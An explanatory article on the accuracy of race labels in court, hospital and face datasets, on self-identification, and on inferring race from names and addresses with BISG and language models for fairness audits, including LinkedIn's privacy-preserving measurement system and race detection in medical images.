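The extra white and Black prisoners come mainly from a disagreement between two sets of self-reports, rather than from correcting officers' mistakes. In the 2016 survey, 11.3% of state prisoners reported more than one race. The Bureau publishes no count for multiracial prisoners, so they are missing from the white and Black totals. Under the composite, only 0.4% of prisoners fall into the residual category that includes multiracial people.

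Finlay and colleagues argue that the survey figure is too high. It would imply that multiracial and other adults go to prison at more than three times the rate of Black adults, although they are no worse off on any of the economic measures the researchers checked. The survey also covered only 364 of 2,001 prisons, and 30% of the prisoners approached did not take part. But the composite cannot capture anyone who began to identify as multiracial after 2010, and the Social Security categories did not include "multiracial". The true number could be far from both figures.

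### Patient records

Hospitals collect race less consistently than prisons. Some ask patients, while at others a clerk or nurse may decide by looking. Reid, Obure and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, compared the hospital records of 727,079 births in Florida with birth certificates, on which mothers report their own race. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", but the calculations are the same:

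| Mother's group on the birth certificate | Recall (sensitivity) | Precision (positive predictive value) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 90% |
| Black | 92% | 96% |
| Hispanic | 81% | 91% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57% | 85% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28% | 25% |

Hospitals recorded 30% of Native American mothers as Asian or Pacific Islander, slightly more than they recorded correctly. The researchers excluded 13,743 multiracial mothers because the hospital records had no category for them.

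The very low precision for Native American women is partly due to their small numbers. Suppose a state has 1,000 Native American mothers and 700,000 others. If hospitals label 300 of the 1,000 correctly and mislabel one in a thousand of the others as Native American, the records will list 1,000 mothers as Native American, 700 of them wrongly.

This is why a third measure, specificity, can be misleading. Specificity is the share of people outside a group whom the records correctly leave out of it, and in this example it is 99.9%. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of health records with self-reports by Klinger and colleagues. Specificity was 98.8% for Black patients and 99.8% for Hispanic patients, but sensitivity was only 70.9% and 83.8%. The 70.9% figure also shows that records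 do not always capture Black people well.

Reid and colleagues then tested whether the errors changed a measured health gap. They calculated each group's rate of severe maternal morbidity (life-threatening complications of childbirth) once with each label. Statewide, the rates for most groups hardly changed, but the rate for Native American women was 78.7% higher with the hospital's label. (In one passage of the discussion, they write that the rate was underestimated, which contradicts their results.) At individual hospitals, the errors varied much more and tended to understate the rate for Hispanic women. A label that works for a state report may therefore be unsuitable for auditing one hospital.

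In Minnesota, Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error, people wrongly recorded as Native American. For *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, they searched one county's records for anyone listed at least once as American Indian or Alaska Native, and found 1,271 people. They judged that 225 of them (17.7%) were misclassified, because they had immigrated from outside North America or needed an interpreter, mostly for languages of the Indian subcontinent and Southeast Asia. Some clerks had presumably confused two meanings of "Indian". In any given year, 8–23% of the misclassified people smoked, compared with 39–47% of the rest, so including them would have made smoking among Native Americans look less common than it was.

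The researchers also assigned race labels to the 225 people without asking how they identified, though it seems unlikely that many would have disagreed with the labels.

Besides mixing up categories, records can misstate the race of multiracial patients. At one hospital in New York State, registration clerks ask patients for their race and type in the answer. Proumen, Connolly and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, surveyed 117 patients there and found that the recorded race differed from the patient's own answer in 13% of cases. The records were wrong for all eight multiracial patients, even though the software allowed clerks to enter several races. The researchers suggest that some clerks may not have known this, or that patients may have felt they should pick one.

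British records have a similar weakness. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which hospital records disagreed with self-assigned ethnicity for 74% of the "Mixed" group. It also describes how poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records hid a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers.

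### Face datasets

Court and hospital staff can ask people their race, but the people who label face datasets usually have only a photograph. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined 92 image databases used in facial analysis research. Only 15 labelled individual images by race, and only six of those explained how.

One of the six was MORPH, which contains photographs from public records. Its creators found 33 people whose recorded race differed between pictures. They resolved some cases by taking the most common label and others by looking at the pictures until the team agreed. When they could not guess, as with some mixed-race people, they entered "Other".

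Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, measured how much such datasets agree. They took four that used roughly the same categories (Black, white, Asian and South Asian) and trained a classifier on each to predict the label from the face, so that each classifier would learn its dataset's unwritten rules for assigning race. They then gave all four classifiers the same photographs.

Every classifier did worse on other datasets than on its own. One trained on the BFW dataset predicted 90% of BFW's labels correctly but averaged 72% on the other three datasets. The one trained on FairFace, a more widely used dataset, dropped from 86% to 81%.

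To compare categories, Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. This pattern differs from the court records, where recall was about equally high for white and Black people.

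Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets agreed about Black faces because they contained a narrow range of them. To test this, they collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89 for Gambian faces but 0.58 for Ethiopian ones, 0.94 for Icelandic but 0.49 for Sardinian, and 0.96 for Korean but 0.47 for Filipino. High agreement on a category may therefore mean only that a dataset leaves out the people its labellers would have disagreed about.

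The evidence is limited because each ethnic group had fewer than 50 photographs. Two classifiers can also disagree because they learned from different kinds of picture, rather than because the labellers followed different rules. Khan and Fu checked for this by splitting each dataset into thirds and training a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different datasets did. But the overall margin was small (an average kappa of 0.60 against 0.55 on FairFace's photographs), so differences between the pictures could still explain part of the result.

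Labelling by appearance remains common. For *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), Moussi, Ronval and colleagues had people label 16,256 images by the "perceived ethnicity" of each face, using four groups. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how AI models depict health workers, used the labels that FairFace's annotators had assigned. *SynthFaces* (2026) used labels from a FairFace model, which approximates the annotators' judgements, to report the racial make-up of standard face recognition tests.

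Two recent datasets took labels from the people pictured, either by asking them or by using what they had already declared. One is Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* lists ancestry, pronouns and age group among the attributes that participants reported themselves, and participants can withdraw their images at any time. Nature Asia notes that FHIBE has more self-reported information than the 27 other datasets its creators compared it with, but was difficult and expensive to make. Its ancestry label is not the same as self-identified race, since people with the same ancestry may choose different races.

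The other dataset does record self-identified race. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) collects public videos of 5,103 elected Brazilian politicians, who declare their race or colour when they register as candidates. The options include *parda*, a category based on appearance and social perception that has no exact English equivalent. In the 2022 census, 45% of Brazilians chose it.

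Diano and colleagues tested one face recognition model, which identified almost everyone in clear images, whatever their group. In the worst images, it identified only 19% correctly, doing best for white politicians and worst for those in the "yellow" (East Asian) and indigenous categories. They warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect which category a politician declares.

### The limits of self-identification

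Besides incentives like these, self-identified race has another weakness, which is non-response. Proumen and colleagues selected 241 patients but surveyed only 117. Of the other 124, one refused, and nearly all the rest were missed because they or the interviewers were unavailable. The researchers note that the missing patients may have been sicker. If people without a label differ from the rest in the outcome an auditor is studying, an audit that leaves them out can give the wrong answer.

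Fixed categories also limit how people can describe themselves. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues point out that Brazilians in the United States do not fit comfortably under "Hispanic or Latino". They also cite a survey of 169 public health data systems in New England, 57 of which had a field for race but not for ethnicity.

Multiracial people may not choose a multiracial option even when one is offered. In a US survey cited by Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues, 61% of people with mixed-race ancestry did not describe themselves as multiracial. When people do choose several races, researchers often convert their answers to a single race, a practice called "race bridging". The conversion uses a statistical model of which race earlier multiracial respondents picked when they had to name only one. A person may therefore be given a label they never chose, which the dataset might still describe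 as self-reported.

People's answers change as well. Hudson and colleagues summarise work by Agadjanian, who used five US surveys that asked the same people for their race several years apart:

| Race in the earlier survey | Share who gave a different answer later |
|---|---|
| White | 4% |
| Black | about 4% |
| Asian | 12% |
| Hispanic | 20% |
| Mixed | 52% |
| Other | 73% |

These figures limit how accurate any record can appear. Even if a hospital recorded every patient's own answer perfectly, a survey several years later might disagree with its records for one in five Hispanic patients. That rate of disagreement is far too low to explain the 16% recall in the courts, but it could explain much of the shortfall in Florida's hospitals, where recall was 81%.

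### The dispute over racial fluidity

Events in people's lives may cause some of these changes. Saperstein and Penner argued that imprisonment makes a person more likely to be recorded as Black and less likely to be recorded as white. If they are right, race labels are partly a result of the inequality that researchers use them to measure.

Critics replied that the changes are measurement error. At first this seems unconvincing, because random mistakes should have nothing to do with prison. But an invented example shows how they could. Suppose interviewers record 1,000 people as white in the first year, but 50 of them are Black people whom the interviewers entered wrongly. During the year, 2% of the 950 white people go to prison (19 people), as do 10% of the 50 Black people (5 people). In the second year the interviewers record everyone correctly:

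| | Recorded as white in year 1 | Recorded as Black in year 2 | Share who "changed race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to prison | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Did not go to prison | 976 | 45 | 5% |

In this example, nobody's race changes and prison has no effect on the records, yet prison appears to make people over four times as likely to change from white to Black. This happens because Black people in the example go to prison more often, and correcting a record that wrongly listed a Black person as white looks the same as a change of race.

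Repeated measurements can help separate the two explanations. An isolated mistake should disappear at the next interview, whereas a real shift should last. If prison is the cause, the race labels of people who later go to prison should not change unusually often beforehand.

Agadjanian's figures suggest that change is uncommon among people who identify as white or Black, which supports the critics for those groups. But Finlay and colleagues cite experiments in which a person's clothing and occupation affected how others perceived their race, and an error in an old survey can't explain those results. Social status probably influences how observers classify people whose appearance is ambiguous, but it remains uncertain how much prison itself affects classification, if at all.

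An auditor has reason to worry under either explanation, because both could link the race label to a suspect's criminal record.

### What "accuracy" can mean

Precision and recall compare one set of labels with another that is treated as the standard. If the court's label were the standard and the composite were the one under test, the two measures would swap, giving a recall of 94% and a precision of 16% for Hispanic defendants. Neither measure can show which label is wrong, so researchers have to justify their choice of standard on other grounds.

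The composite also conflicts with some census answers. Among defendants with at least one linked census answer, one or more answers contradicted the composite for 4% of people it counted as white, 22% of those it counted as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 28% of those it counted as Asian or Pacific Islander. If someone answered "white" in 2000 and "American Indian" in 2010, and had no Social Security label, the composite's rule for ties would count them as American Indian. A court label of "white" would then count as an error, even though it matched the person's earlier answer.

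Calling a race label accurate requires specifying what it should match. That could be the person's own answer on a given date, the category most observers would choose, or what one particular officer thought. An auditor can also check only whether the record preserves what someone originally entered.

In the earlier example, a traffic officer recorded Dana Reyes, who ticks "Black" on forms, as Hispanic. The entry is an accurate record of what the officer perceived, but not of how Dana identifies. If a court clerk then enters "white" because the court's system has no Hispanic category, the new label matches neither Dana's answer nor the officer's perception.

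## Race guessed from names, addresses and language models

Many organisations have no records of race, either because the law forbids them to ask or because they avoid the question as sensitive. Those that do ask may get few answers. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race through its voluntary survey. An auditor without these records has to infer race from other data, usually a name and an address.

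### How BISG works

BISG, the surname-and-address formula, combines two public US census tables. One shows the racial make-up of the people with each surname that occurs at least 100 times. The other counts the people of each race in each area, such as a block or a ZIP code.

Write r for a race, s for a surname and g for an area. The auditor wants P(r | s, g), the probability that a person with surname s in area g is of race r. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, start from the definition of conditional probability:

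P(r | s, g) = P(r, s, g) / P(s, g)

The numerator splits into three factors:

P(r, s, g) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(g | r, s)

The surname table supplies P(r | s). No public table supplies P(g | r, s), the share of people with that race and surname who live in area g. BISG therefore uses P(g | r), the share of everyone of that race who lives there. This is only correct if surname and location are independent given race, meaning that among people of the same race, a surname reveals nothing about where someone lives. P(s) is the same for every race, so it cancels out:

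P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all races r′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that Dana Reyes, who ticks "Black" on forms that allow one answer, lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood of 4,000 people. The figures below are invented, and the table leaves out the smaller categories:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
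|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Reyes | 5% | 2% | 78% | 15% |
| Residents of the neighbourhood | 600 | 3,000 | 300 | 100 |
| National population | 200 million | 40 million | 60 million | 20 million |
| Residents per million of the group | 3 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| Share × residents per million | 0.15 | 1.50 | 3.90 | 0.75 |
| BISG probability (divide by the total, 6.30) | 2% | 24% | 62% | 12% |

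Dana's address raises the probability of "Black" from 2% to 24%, but "Hispanic" remains the most likely category. An address can also outweigh a surname. Most Americans named Washington are Black, but in mock estimates by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, a person with that surname in one Puerto Rican ZIP code has a 90.5% probability of being Hispanic and an 8.4% probability of being Black.

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds one more factor, P(f | r), the share of people of each race who have the first name f. Suppose that the number of people called Dana per 10,000 is 8 among white people, 8 among Black people, 2 among Hispanic people and 4 among Asian people. Multiplying the products in the table by these numbers gives 1.2, 12, 7.8 and 3, a total of 24. The probability of "Black" is now 50% and that of "Hispanic" is 32.5%, so "Black" has replaced "Hispanic" as the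 most likely category.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Relatives often share a surname and live near each other, which breaks the assumption, and migration can break it too. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. That error does little harm, since nearly everyone named Kim is Asian wherever they live. It matters more for a surname like Lee, which many white and Black people also have. If Asian people named Lee cluster in Koreatown more than other Asian Americans do, BISG will understate the chance that a Lee who lives there is Asian.

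BIFSG also assumes that first names are independent of surnames among people of the same race, which is false. For example, people with Vietnamese surnames are far more likely to have Vietnamese first names than Korean ones, though the census counts both Vietnamese and Korean people as Asian.

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, measured how far voter files in Florida and North Carolina depart from the assumption. Within a racial group, differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in names beyond what chance would produce. That share is small, but the departure could be larger in areas smaller than a county, because relatives may live on the same street, and BISG often uses areas as small as a block.

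Whether or not this assumption holds, BISG tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the formula relies heavily on the address to tell them apart. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest ZIP code areas and over 65% in the richest.

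### Keeping probabilities or choosing a category

An auditor can keep all of Dana's probabilities or record only the most likely category. An auditor using the surname-and-address version with the 50% threshold that Guidehouse reviewed at Meta would count Dana as Hispanic.

Assigning each person the most likely category is simple, but it can leave a minority out of the count entirely. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% probability of being white and a 40% probability of being Black. Assigning the most likely category produces 100 white people and no Black people, while adding up the probabilities gives 60 white people and 40 Black people.

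Chasalow and colleagues show the same effect in Florida's voter file. When they assigned each voter the most likely racial category, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2 points. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they underestimated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

To use probabilities in a fairness measure, an auditor counts each person fractionally in every group:

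rate for group j = Σ pᵢⱼ × vᵢ / Σ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i belongs to group j, and vᵢ is the outcome, for example 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal. Approving Dana's loan adds 0.24 to both the numerator and the denominator of the Black approval rate, while refusing it adds 0.24 to the denominator only.

Probabilities work better than single labels for an audit that reports group totals. They are less useful for deciding what happened to a particular person, and they need to be well calibrated: of the people given a 70% probability of being Hispanic, about 70% should be Hispanic. Both methods can still bias the measured gap between groups, and statisticians have developed corrections.

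### Asking a language model

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text in which names appear alongside people's ethnicity, so they can guess race without a census table. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested this on voters who had stated their race when they registered. Dasanaike told the model that it was an expert in American names, gave it a voter's full name and county, and asked it to choose one of five categories: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other. The main samples were 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

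The table shows each method's recall in Florida. The language model is Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash.

| Voters' own answer | BISG (surname and county) | BISG with first and middle names | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| All | 68.2% | 78.0% | 83.8% |

Standard BISG missed more than half of Black and Asian voters. Adding first and middle names helped considerably. The last two columns are the fair comparison, because both methods had the full name. Gemini was 5.8 points better overall because it did better on Black and Asian voters, though it did slightly worse on white and Hispanic voters. In North Carolina, Gemini mislabelled 15.6% of white voters, about twice as many as BISG with full names.

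The overall figures understate how well BISG would do in practice because they come from equal-sized racial groups, while about 60% of voters in both states are white, the group BISG recognises best. Recall within each group does not depend on the sample's racial mix. Comparisons across samples can also mislead. The abstract of the January paper compared an accuracy of 84.7% for Gemini with 68.2% for BISG, but the Gemini figure came from a sample of 300 voters on which BISG scored 79.8%.

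Most language models have a much smaller advantage than Gemini, or none. Dasanaike ran 35 of them on 2,000 voters from each of four states, with as little step-by-step reasoning as each allowed. Thirty beat standard BISG in every state, but only one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, beat BISG with full names in all four. More reasoning sometimes made the results far worse. With reasoning set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of the balanced sample as white, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 33%. When the prompt contained only a name and location, GPT-4o refused to answer or gave an unlisted category for 1,842 of 2,000 voters. An auditor who doesn't first test a model on some labelled names could get a very bad audit.

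Language models can reduce the link between neighbourhood wealth and misclassification. Using Gemini instead of BISG roughly halved that link for Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but not in Florida or for Hispanic voters.

### Whether the models had memorised the voters

North Carolina publishes its voter file online, race included, so a model might have seen the answers during training. Dasanaike tested for this in several ways:

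- *Files that are hard to get.* Alabama charges about $37,000 for its voter file and South Carolina restricts access, and neither state has posted its file online. The advantage over standard BISG held in both.
- *New voters.* Gemini labelled 81.8% of North Carolinians who first registered in 2025 correctly, against 84.5% of those who had registered by 2010. The new voters could not have been in its training data as voters.
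- *Shuffled names.* Dasanaike combined first names and surnames from different voters of the same race, producing full names that appear in neither state's file. Accuracy rose slightly, from 83.2% to 84.2% in Florida and from 82.0% to 84.5% in North Carolina.
- *Rare surnames.* For surnames missing from the census list, Gemini scored 86.5% and BISG 42.9%, because BISG had only the address to go on.

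Together these results make it very unlikely that Gemini was simply looking people up. The test of new voters is the weakest because, with only 400 people in each group, it could not have detected a small effect. Gemini may still have learned from voter files which names are common among Black or Asian people, but that is general knowledge about names, which BISG also takes from a table.

### ℓBISG: replacing the surname table with lists

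BISG needs a table of surnames by race, and few countries have one. Even the US table does not separate, say, Chinese from Japanese Americans. Chasalow and colleagues designed list-powered BISG (ℓBISG), which they first released in October 2026, for these cases. It works as follows:

1. The researcher obtains a list of typical surnames for each group, for instance by asking a language model for them.
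2. Software converts every surname in the data into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar names close together. A classifier then scores how well each name fits each group's list, so that Fernandez can score highly even if only Hernandez is on the Hispanic list.
3. An algorithm sorts names with similar scores into clusters.
4. The researcher compares how common each cluster is in different areas with the racial make-up of those areas, and works out what share of each group belongs to the cluster.
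5. Bayes' rule combines that share with the make-up of a person's area, as in BISG.

The fourth step is where the race information comes from. Suppose that one area is 90% white and 10% Asian, and 8% of its residents have names in a certain cluster. Another area is half white and half Asian, and the figure there is 32%. If w and a are the shares of white and Asian people whose names are in the cluster, then:

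0.9w + 0.1a = 0.08

0.5w + 0.5a = 0.32

The solution is w = 0.02 and a = 0.62. In the first area, someone with a name in the cluster has a 77.5% probability (0.062/0.08) of being Asian. Real data have many more areas than groups, and regression finds the best fit.

ℓBISG cannot skip this step and treat the list scores as probabilities. The language model put "Lee" on its Asian list, but most Floridians named Lee are white or Black. Only 17% of Florida voters with a surname on the Asian list were Asian, and only 25% of those with a surname on the Black list were Black.

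Clusters also make the independence assumption easier to satisfy. If one county's Hispanic residents are mostly of Mexican origin and another's are mostly Cuban, their surnames will differ, which breaks BISG's assumption. ℓBISG's assumption can still hold if each cluster covers the same share of Hispanic residents in both counties.

On a million voters from each state, ℓBISG almost matched standard BISG for white voters and for Hispanic voters in Florida. It did worse for Black and Asian voters and for Hispanic voters in North Carolina. An American auditor who needs only the usual broad categories therefore has little reason to switch. ℓBISG is more useful for finer categories or for a country without a surname table.

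### People the tests leave out

None of these recall figures covers multiracial or Native American people. Dasanaike sampled only four groups, and Chasalow and colleagues put Native Americans into a residual category for which they report no separate accuracy. Hospital records are often wrong for these groups too, and an auditor cannot assume that imputation would correct them. Badrinarayanan and colleagues note reports that BISG works less well for younger people, possibly because its census data are old.

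Accuracy depends on how distinctive a group's names are. When Dasanaike asked Gemini to infer the religious sect of Lebanese voters, it identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. Dasanaike warns that language models may disadvantage multiracial and culturally assimilated people because their names are not typical of their group.

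### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn could have audited its algorithms using only the 6% of members who had stated their race, but those members differ from the rest. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) estimated that 23% of white and 22% of Black members hold senior jobs, compared with 35% and 33% of survey respondents. The company tried to correct for the difference statistically, but the corrected results showed only the right direction of bias, not the right size. It also rejected guessing race from members' affiliations, partly because that would mean assigning a race to each person.

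The system it built combines the survey with BISG and divides the work between two teams inside the company. The responsible AI team handles the race data, and the product team has the scores and outcomes of the algorithm under test.

1. The responsible AI team takes the survey answers and randomly replaces 5.26% of them with another category, so nobody who sees an entry can be certain that it is the member's real answer.
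2. The team calculates BISG probabilities from surnames and ZIP codes, and combines them with the altered survey answers. It lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount, which makes survey answers harder to tell apart from estimates.
3. Both teams encrypt their member IDs in a way that allows them to match the two datasets without showing each other who is in them.
4. The product team encrypts the outcomes using a method that permits addition, and multiplication by known numbers, without decryption. The responsible AI team uses the race probabilities as weights and adds up the encrypted outcomes for each group.
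5. The product team decrypts the group totals and divides them to get each group's average. The system then deletes the data on individual members.

The random replacement follows a formula from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a dataset can reveal about one person. With six categories and a privacy setting of ε, the team keeps a true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5). LinkedIn chose ε = 4.5, so each true answer has a 94.74% chance of being kept. That is weak protection by itself, because a recorded "Asian" is about 90 times more likely to come from a member who chose "Asian" than from one who chose another category, such as "white". Osoba and colleagues accept this weakness and rely on the encryption, the deletion and limits on which tests the company may run.

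These measures should make it hard for one team to misuse the data. They offer less protection against LinkedIn as a whole, since the company employs both teams and already holds the surnames, ZIP codes and survey answers.

### What LinkedIn's validation found

Osoba and colleagues compared the estimates with survey answers using cross-entropy, a score that worsens when an estimate gives a low probability to the category a person chose. Adding first names made no meaningful difference. Using first names and surnames without ZIP codes slightly improved the overall score but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. LinkedIn therefore kept standard BISG.

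This differs from the result on the voter files, where first and middle names raised accuracy by almost ten points. LinkedIn used a different table of first names and a different measure of success, and its test covered only members who had answered the survey. Any of these might explain the discrepancy.

The company then used the system to test two ranking algorithms and found no statistically significant racial bias in either. For the algorithm that ranks members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else. For the algorithm that recommends items, it compared recommendation quality across all six census categories.

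These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that a member whose surname and ZIP code reveal little about race counts almost equally towards every group. If a test includes many such members, they pull the group averages together and make any disparity look smaller. The confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty in BISG. LinkedIn reported a disparity only if the intervals did not overlap, which is stricter than necessary because intervals can overlap even when the difference between groups is significant. The tests also excluded residents of some states because of local privacy laws.

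In a separate check on artificial data, the encrypted calculation was within 0.0003 of the right answer. The arithmetic is therefore reliable, and the doubts are about the race estimates it uses.

### What an imputed label measures

Imputed race is an estimate of self-identified race, so a BISG probability of 62% for "Hispanic" means about 62% of people named Reyes in a neighbourhood like Dana's would be expected to choose that category. The probability describes people who share Dana's name and surroundings, and cannot account for how Dana would answer.

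This way of labelling is closer to ascription than to self-identification, because Dana has no say in it and the evidence is the kind an observer would use. The traffic officer who read "Reyes" on Dana's licence and wrote "Hispanic" made the same error that BISG produced, for much the same reason.

Imputed race is most plausible as a stand-in for the race a decision-maker perceives when the decision-maker sees only a name and address, as with a written job application. It fails when the decision-maker meets the applicant. BISG will probably classify a Black man named Miller in a white suburb as white, but a landlord who shows him a flat will see that he is Black. If the landlord then rejects him, the audit will count most of that rejection as the rejection of a white applicant.

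Language models might come closer to perceived race, since they learn from what people write about each other. The evidence is thin, because the voter-file tests compare them only with people's own answers. In one test by Dasanaike, on 1,000 local officials whose race other researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini agreed with 90.4% of the labels, against 84.5% for BISG. But Gemini may have recognised some of these politicians. Its accuracy fell to 81.4% without the name of the city, which could be because the city helped it identify the person or because a city is itself a useful clue to race. A better test would compare the model's guesses with guesses people make from names. Airbnb avoids the problem by using human annotators to measure perceived race directly.

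LinkedIn's method also raises a question of consent, because it estimates the race of members who chose not to answer the company's survey. LinkedIn says that it never assigns anyone a race, because it calculates only probabilities and soon deletes them. This is a real difference from Facebook's "ethnic affinity" labels, which advertisers could use to exclude people. Badrinarayanan and colleagues say members can opt out in their privacy settings, but this only helps those who know about the system.

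LinkedIn's privacy measures also conflict with Benthall and Haynes's proposed rule that every race label carry a note of who assigned it and how. LinkedIn makes survey answers hard to distinguish from BISG estimates, because a note on each record would expose the members who answered. A reasonable compromise would be to report, for the dataset as a whole, the shares of labels that came from the survey and from BISG, and the census year of the tables. LinkedIn's tables date from 2010, and the Census Bureau released the 2020 surname table only in April 2026.

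## Testing whether data without race labels still reveals race

A surname and an address are often enough to estimate someone's race, and other data can unintentionally reveal it too. A lender that deletes the race field from its application forms therefore can't assume that the remaining data doesn't reveal race. To check, an auditor can train a separate model to predict race from the same inputs the lender's model receives.

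### The procedure

Researchers call the second model a probe. The auditor needs race labels for a sample of people, even though the audited system never receives them, and then takes these steps:

1. Note who assigned the labels, and set some people aside for testing. The split has to be by person. If one patient has X-rays in both parts, the probe can score well by recognising the patient.
2. Train the probe on the system's inputs or on its internal representation. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers and calculates its decision from that list. The auditor freezes the network, so that the list stays the same, and trains only the probe.
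3. Measure how well the probe predicts race for the people set aside, and compare this with a baseline. Guessing is the lowest baseline. A more demanding one is a simple model that receives only characteristics known to differ between the groups, such as age and diagnosis.
4. Remove a suspected proxy, train a new probe on the altered data and measure again. An old probe might fail simply because the altered data look unfamiliar to it.

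The usual measure is the AUC, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen person outside it, counting ties as half. Suppose a probe for "Black" gives three Black patients scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three other patients 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The Black patient has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs (three for the first patient and two each for the second and third), so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

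Unlike overall accuracy, AUC doesn't reward a probe for putting everyone in the largest group. A probe that did so would score 0.5.

### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believed nobody could do. They trained the networks on scans labelled with self-reported race. When they trained a network on one source of chest X-rays and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the datasets and the racial group.

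They then tested the obvious explanations by giving simple models only the suspected clues:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

Removing suspected clues from the images made little difference. Black patients tend to have denser bones, so the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears, and the AUC for Black patients stayed around 0.95. In most cases, networks identified race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They even performed well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

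*Not Color Blind* (2021) had reported a similar result for photographs of the retina. These photographs show pigmentation, so the study reduced pictures of premature babies' retinas to black-and-white maps of the blood vessels. A network could still predict race from the maps.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that it could be impossible to make medical models "colorblind" by removing racial information. Their evidence covers only Asian, Black and white patients. They left out Hispanic patients because the datasets differed in how they recorded them, and Native American patients because there were too few. Hospital and court records are least reliable for these two groups, so it is uncertain how well the result would extend to them.

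### Why the prediction succeeds

Networks may predict race by detecting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested this on ultrasound videos of the heart. Their networks predicted sex well but race only weakly, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. The researchers then varied the mix of patients in the training data. At one extreme, all the white patients were male and all the others female, so a network could predict race by detecting sex. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the balance of sex or age.

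This explanation fits heart ultrasound better than chest X-rays. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together gave Gichoya and colleagues an AUC of only 0.65, far below what the X-rays gave. But their list of characteristics was incomplete. When they trained a network on X-rays with the same distribution of diseases in each group, the AUC was 0.75, which suggests that disease may matter more than the diagnostic labels alone indicate. (A smaller training set might also lower the figure.)

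Recent work suggests that the racial signal in the images comes from how staff take them and from parts of the body that doctors aren't examining. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. It attributed the separation between racial groups to how the images were taken, not to anatomy. This is a useful lead but not proof, since the system's top-ranked description matched the experts' answer in only 47% of test cases.

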